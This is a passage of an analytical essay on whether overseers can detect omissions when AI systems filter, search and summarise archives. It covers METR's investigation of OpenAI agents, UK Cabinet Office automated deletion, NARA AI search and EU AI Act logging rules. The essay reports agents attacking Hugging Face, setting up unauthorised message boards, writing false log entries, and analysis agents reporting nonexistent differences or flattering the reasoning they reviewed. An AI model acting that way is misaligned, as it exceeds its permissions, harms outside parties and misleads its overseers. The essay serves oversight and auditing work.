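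Hugging Face's own records could help test for attackers that never used the board. The Decoder reports that the company's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator could pick some at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face had noticed the attack without OpenAI's help, and had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, at least a week after the first problematic behaviour.

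Some of the log entries were false. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in altering or deleting others, but it could not rule this out.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, since most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but often had to start from passages the agents had picked out.

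GPT-5.6 Sol was also analyzing transcripts from agents that ran on it, which made up 122 of the 1,196 in the larger set. METR found that its analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and that they may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. It saw no case of an analysis agent lying, but wasn't confident it would have detected one. METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute. A model from another company might have missed some of the same things, but it would not have been analyzing transcripts from its own copies.

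The investigation was also limited in scope. It focused on one week in July and on seven questions that METR had agreed with OpenAI, which did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

### METR's work on Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic sounds broader. It initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives METR access to transcripts outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information. If METR can choose which transcripts to read, its investigation will depend less on the company's own searches than the one at OpenAI did.

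As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. Its 5 November report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the incident investigation. METR (2026) also ran an "initial scan" of its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking external organisations. It promised a more detailed update.

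The November work gives one example of what wider access can reveal. METR read the public version and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redactions protect commercially sensitive information that could also help others go faster, but acknowledged that they make it harder for outsiders to "check METR's work".

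## Will overseers keep independent records as more archives pass through AI systems?

METR could test OpenAI's search because the raw transcripts still existed and OpenAI agreed to hand them over. Neither will always be true, particularly once AI systems also decide what an organisation keeps. A pessimist can set out the worry in four premises:

1. People can correct an AI system's omissions only if they have evidence of them.
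2. Such evidence has to come from an independent record.
3. Independent records become scarcer as AI use spreads.
4. There are more omissions to correct, because AI systems write more of the lists and summaries that people rely on.

If all four are true, the ability to correct omissions falls as the need for it rises.

The argument's fourth premise is close to a wider thesis about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that institutions serve people fairly well today partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need would fade as AI systems took over those roles. The first two premises come from auditing, and the third is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss archives or completeness tests.

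They do offer some support for the third premise. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't, and they write that any human review of an AI system's decisions may "depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". They also think we lack "external reference points" for measuring how well many institutions serve people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about records doesn't require that assumption, because records could become scarcer even with today's models if enough offices adopted them.

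The first premise is slightly too strong. A regulator could buy a better AI system and end up with fewer omissions without identifying any, though it wouldn't know whether the number had fallen. The second premise holds up better. Even planted letters fit it, because the official who writes them also records what should appear. Most of the argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is about what archives and offices actually do.

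### Deleting 1.66 million files

AI does the most lasting harm to independence when it decides what an archive keeps, because nobody can go back to the records it rejected. The UK's Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, has used software for this since 2022. The volume of files left it little choice. *Conquering the digital heap* (2023), published by the Cabinet Office, describes a store of over 11 million files that one person would have needed 59 years to read. Hiring 59 people for a year would have cost more than £2 million. The department's total holdings grew from 305 million digital objects in 2018–19 to 634 million in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal*.

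The software is simpler than a modern AI model. According to the Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review*, it scores each file by words and phrases that tend to appear in important records or in worthless ones, and staff set the cut-off. The team considered machine learning but had too few labelled files to train it. The software has reviewed 5.1 million files, and in July 2022 the department permanently deleted 1,663,180 files.

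When the software cannot read any text in a PDF, it recommends deleting the file if its name and folder include at least one term typical of worthless files and none typical of valuable ones. The department's example is a PDF called "RE inv: August workshop". If that PDF were a scan of a signed letter, the recommendation would still be based on the file's name and folder.

The safeguards are better than those in many AI projects. Staff test the software on a random sample of labelled files, and less than 1 percent may be wrongly marked for deletion. A records officer must approve each deletion, and the team keeps a list of the deleted files and the code that picked them. In the pilot, the software was wrong at most about 0.6 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for people. Under the old paper-based method, reviewers often destroyed files without recording why.

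But a limit of 1 percent has the same weakness as a low elusion rate. One percent of the deleted files is about 16,600. If one file in 20 of the 5.1 million had historic value, the department could have lost 6.5 percent of the valuable files and still met its standard. The department sometimes words the limit as a share of all the files reviewed, which would allow a loss of 51,000 files, or 20 percent of the valuable ones. The test is also fairly imprecise. The department's rule of thumb for very large collections is a sample of 1,000, and six errors in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 percent.

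Before a deletion, staff can open any file on the deletion list and check whether it should be kept. Afterwards they have only its title and the reason for its removal, so the third premise is right in this case.

The government guidance *Using AI to manage the digital heap*, updated in November 2025, suggests that AI summaries of folders could help staff decide which folders to keep, and tells them to test whether the summaries are complete enough. It also raises the more drastic idea of keeping an AI-written daily summary of each person's chat messages and routinely deleting many of the messages. The guidance calls this idea "in its infancy". If a department did this, the summary would be the only surviving record of the deleted messages, so staff could not check it against them for omissions. Fox and colleagues could find omissions in AI-written clinical notes only because they had the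 transcripts.

Other archives have been more cautious. The US National Archives and Records Administration publishes an inventory of its AI projects, last updated in February 2026, and none of the projects involves choosing which records to keep. The National Archives' *Using AI for digital selection in government*, which describes an older British trial, concluded that commercial AI tools could help records managers select files but couldn't replace their expertise. But the pressure to automate is strong. The National Archives' *Digital ASSR Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (2025) warns that without machine assistance departments will transfer their records late.

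*Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study by researchers at Loughborough and Oxford, reports that John Sheridan of The National Archives expects the work to develop into a series of sieves, in which simple tools filter first and more capable models then pick out material for experts. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but they will see only what passes every sieve, so their corrections will not catch material that was wrongly filtered out, a problem known as partial verification.

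### A search for everything about Amelia Earhart

Even an archive that keeps every record can become harder to audit if people can reach the records only through an AI search tool. Without a full listing, an auditor cannot draw a random sample.

NARA holds 13 billion records, according to Reilly, who works there on public access. Its AI inventory includes pilots for searching the public catalogue by meaning, searching presidential emails and drafting catalogue descriptions. NARA also plans to use AI to find records for freedom of information requests, and to offer a chat interface to the archives.

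NARA already uses AI search to retrieve "all" government records on Amelia Earhart's last flight, after a presidential directive of September 2025 called for their release. NARA writes that the technology "ensures the accurate and timely release" of the records, but the inventory entry gives no estimate of recall. Random sampling wouldn't help estimate it, because Earhart papers are so rare among 13 billion records. NARA could instead test the search with documents that historians already cite, such as the radio logs of the Coast Guard ship that was waiting for her.

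So far, AI search mostly gives people another way to search archives that still have catalogues. The National Archives' *Addressing offensive terminology in our catalogue* (2026) puts the British catalogue at more than 37 million descriptions, written by hundreds or thousands of people over many years. Some of the newer tools are at an early stage. Wilson's *Prototyping semantic search for case law* (2026) describes a research project on searching British court judgments. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) covers work on whether and how the archive's legal data can be made ready for AI.

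If an AI model writes a catalogue's descriptions, the catalogue still shows which records exist, but an auditor can no longer rely on it as an independent account of what they contain. *AI-Assisted Description and Community Engagement at the National Archives and Records Administration* (Reilly, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude among the tools NARA has tested for this work. If Claude left a detail out of a description, an auditor who later used Claude to search the descriptions would not find it. NARA has a label for AI-generated contributions, described in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) / Machine Generated Label*, so an auditor can at least see when to open the document itself.

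AI can also make records easier to audit. In 2022 NARA used AI to read the handwritten names in the 1950 census, so people could search for relatives on the day the census became public. The tool will have misread some names, but before then there was no name index to test.

### Logs that nobody has to keep

Suppose an official at an American agency asks an AI platform for every complaint about brakes and pastes the answer into a report. The report is a federal record, which the agency can't destroy at will, but the platform's log of the search may not be a federal record. According to NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a log doesn't become one just because the AI system retains it. It does if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. Even then it might count as an "intermediary" record, which the agency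 may destroy once it has produced the next record.

NARA has practical reasons for not treating every AI query as a federal record, since agencies would have to keep too many trivial records. It also suggests that an agency may need to keep the prompts its staff use in freedom of information searches, in case it has to explain the search in court. But an auditor who asks two years later which files the tool opened may find that nobody kept the log. Even if someone had, it would be weak evidence of completeness because it comes from the system under audit.

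### Staff who stop reading

People may also lose the habit of reading sources. Reviewers at the British Foreign Office used to look at every document before its release. FCDO Services' *Using AI to process digital records* describes an AI tool, launched in 2019, that lets reviewers "spend less time analysing material". Kulveit and colleagues predict that organisations will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task, even before it does. If they are right, an archive may eventually have nobody who can label a random sample well.

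Whether overseers will keep independent records depends on their incentives, and for digital records they may have little existing capacity to lose. The Cabinet Office had never tried to review digital documents at scale before its software existed. Records staff in most departments told The National Archives that they lacked digital skills.

Archives were incomplete before AI too. *Digital Records Review*, a 2015 British government report, blamed many of the practical problems on how badly departments organised their digital data. The historian Daniel Lomas recounts that in 2011 the Foreign Office had to disclose thousands of colonial-era papers, known as the "migrated archives". The third premise is about a decline in independent records, but a badly kept archive may not have had much of an independent record to begin with.

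### Scanning the whole archive

AI has also made it affordable to read an entire archive. At the price of Fox and colleagues' cheapest judge, 0.4 cents per clinical note, a model could read the Cabinet Office's 11 million files for about $44,000, compared with more than £2 million for people. Reading all 13 billion of NARA's records would cost about $52 million, plus the much larger cost of scanning the paper ones. Many files are longer than a clinical note, so the real cost might be several times higher, but still far less than paying people to read them.

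This is probably the best reply to the pessimist because it is a direct objection to the third premise. No archive of this size has ever had a verdict on every document.

People would still need to check a random sample of what the model rejected, and the scan can't cover files the archive has already deleted.

### Records that outsiders keep

Organisations don't control all the evidence about what they do. If the regulator's AI system loses a complaint, the driver may still have a copy, the garage has an invoice and the insurer has a claim. A bank has a record of what it lent, and a website operator can see who connected. Each party keeps these records for its own business, but they also serve as limited external reference points. Someone will probably keep a second record of financial dealings as long as people disagree about money.

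Outsiders can't help check for records that never leave an organisation, such as an unsent memo. Someone also has to know whom to ask, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. The records may also become more alike. If the garage, the insurer and the regulator all use the same AI product to turn phone calls into notes, all three sets of notes may omit a vaguely described brake failure, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

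### What the EU AI Act will require

Governments can also require companies to keep logs. *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Ordinary code can write these logs without the AI model selecting what to include, but the developer still decides which events the code records.

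Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that developers must keep these logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6) sets the same minimum, according to FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026). Six months is short for this purpose, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. By then, a company that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have had no log of it.

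The most detailed logging rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input data "for which the search has led to a match", and who verified the results. The rule doesn't list inputs that led to no match, so if the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, a log that meets only the minimum won't contain the image an auditor would need to discover the failure. There may be a good privacy reason not to store the face of everyone who walks past a camera, but the resulting log is much better for vouching than for tracing.

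None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates:

| AI systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by those dates | When their design changes significantly |
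| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The regulator's complaint search would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would most archive catalogues. The regulation also lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems, order the companies it supervises to retain documents, and fine them for incomplete answers. These powers may deter some omissions, but to prove that an answer was incomplete, the AI Office needs something to compare it with.

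### Sixty-seven hours of reading

The cheapest protection is to have a person read a random sample of the archive, which needs no new law or technology. Reading 2,000 documents at two minutes each takes about 67 hours and costs roughly £1,400 at the salaries implied by the Cabinet Office's estimate. The same sample size works for an archive of 100,000 documents or 13 billion, because the precision of the result depends on the sample and hardly at all on the size of the archive.

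If one document in 20 belongs on the list, the sample will include about 100 that belong. If the AI system found 80 of those, its recall is probably between 71 and 87 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish a system that misses a tenth of the population from one that misses half.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that rules requiring human oversight will mostly be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Requiring a sample that takes one person two weeks sacrifices very little value. A company may still refuse, since the result could embarrass it or help an opponent in court. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* couldn't draw such a sample because LinkedIn held the files.

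Sampling also fails for rare items, and it can't include anything an earlier filter removed. After the Cabinet Office's deletion, about 3.4 million of the 5.1 million files remained. An official who samples those can measure how well a search tool finds the surviving records, but learns nothing about the 1.66 million deleted files.

An archive could partly solve this by keeping a random 1 percent of the files it has marked for deletion, which would have been about 16,600 files in this case. Later auditors could read some of them and estimate what the archive lost by deleting the rest. Files with personal data would need special handling, because one reason for deleting old files is that the department has no right to keep them forever.

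### A score that stays at 96 percent

An archive can lose coverage for years without any of its tests showing it. Suppose an archive has 10,000 documents about a dam, and people have listed all of them. Each year the archive installs a new AI search tool and tests it by checking how many documents on the previous year's list the new tool finds. Every tool finds 96 percent of the previous list and nothing else. Its results become the list for the next test. (The figures are illustrative.)

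| Year | Documents on the previous list | Found by the new tool | Score | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 9,600 | 9,216 | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 8,493 | 8,154 | 96% | 82% |
| 10 | 6,925 | 6,648 | 96% | 66% |

After *t* years, true recall is 0.96ᵗ, but the score stays the same. Each test is accurate for what it measures, and no single year's loss looks alarming. By year 10, a third of the documents are missing, and the staff who remember the original list may have left.

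The example is harsh, because a new tool would normally also find some documents that the old one missed. Suppose each tool recovers 10 percent of whatever the previous list lacked. Coverage then stops falling once the gains equal the losses:

0.10 × (1 − recall) = 0.04 × recall

which gives a recall of about 71 percent. The list settles at about 7,140 documents, losing about 286 each year and gaining about 286 others. Its length is steady and the score is still 96 percent. But now there is a clue, because every recovered document proves that the old list was incomplete. Someone has to look at the additions to notice, and a tester who treats the old list as the answer key may record them as errors.

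The archive could prevent this by keeping the first list and testing every new tool against it. The scores would then fall to 92, 82 and 66 percent, and someone would ask why. A fixed list goes out of date as new documents arrive, so people should also read a new random sample of documents each year.

Even a fresh sample won't reveal the losses if the archive deletes whatever each year's tool misses. By the tenth test, only 6,925 documents about the dam are left, and the new tool finds 6,648 of them. An official who carefully reads a perfect random sample will conclude that recall is about 96 percent, which is correct for the documents that still exist. Only the first list, the deletion records, or a copy kept by someone outside the archive could reveal the 3,075 deleted documents.
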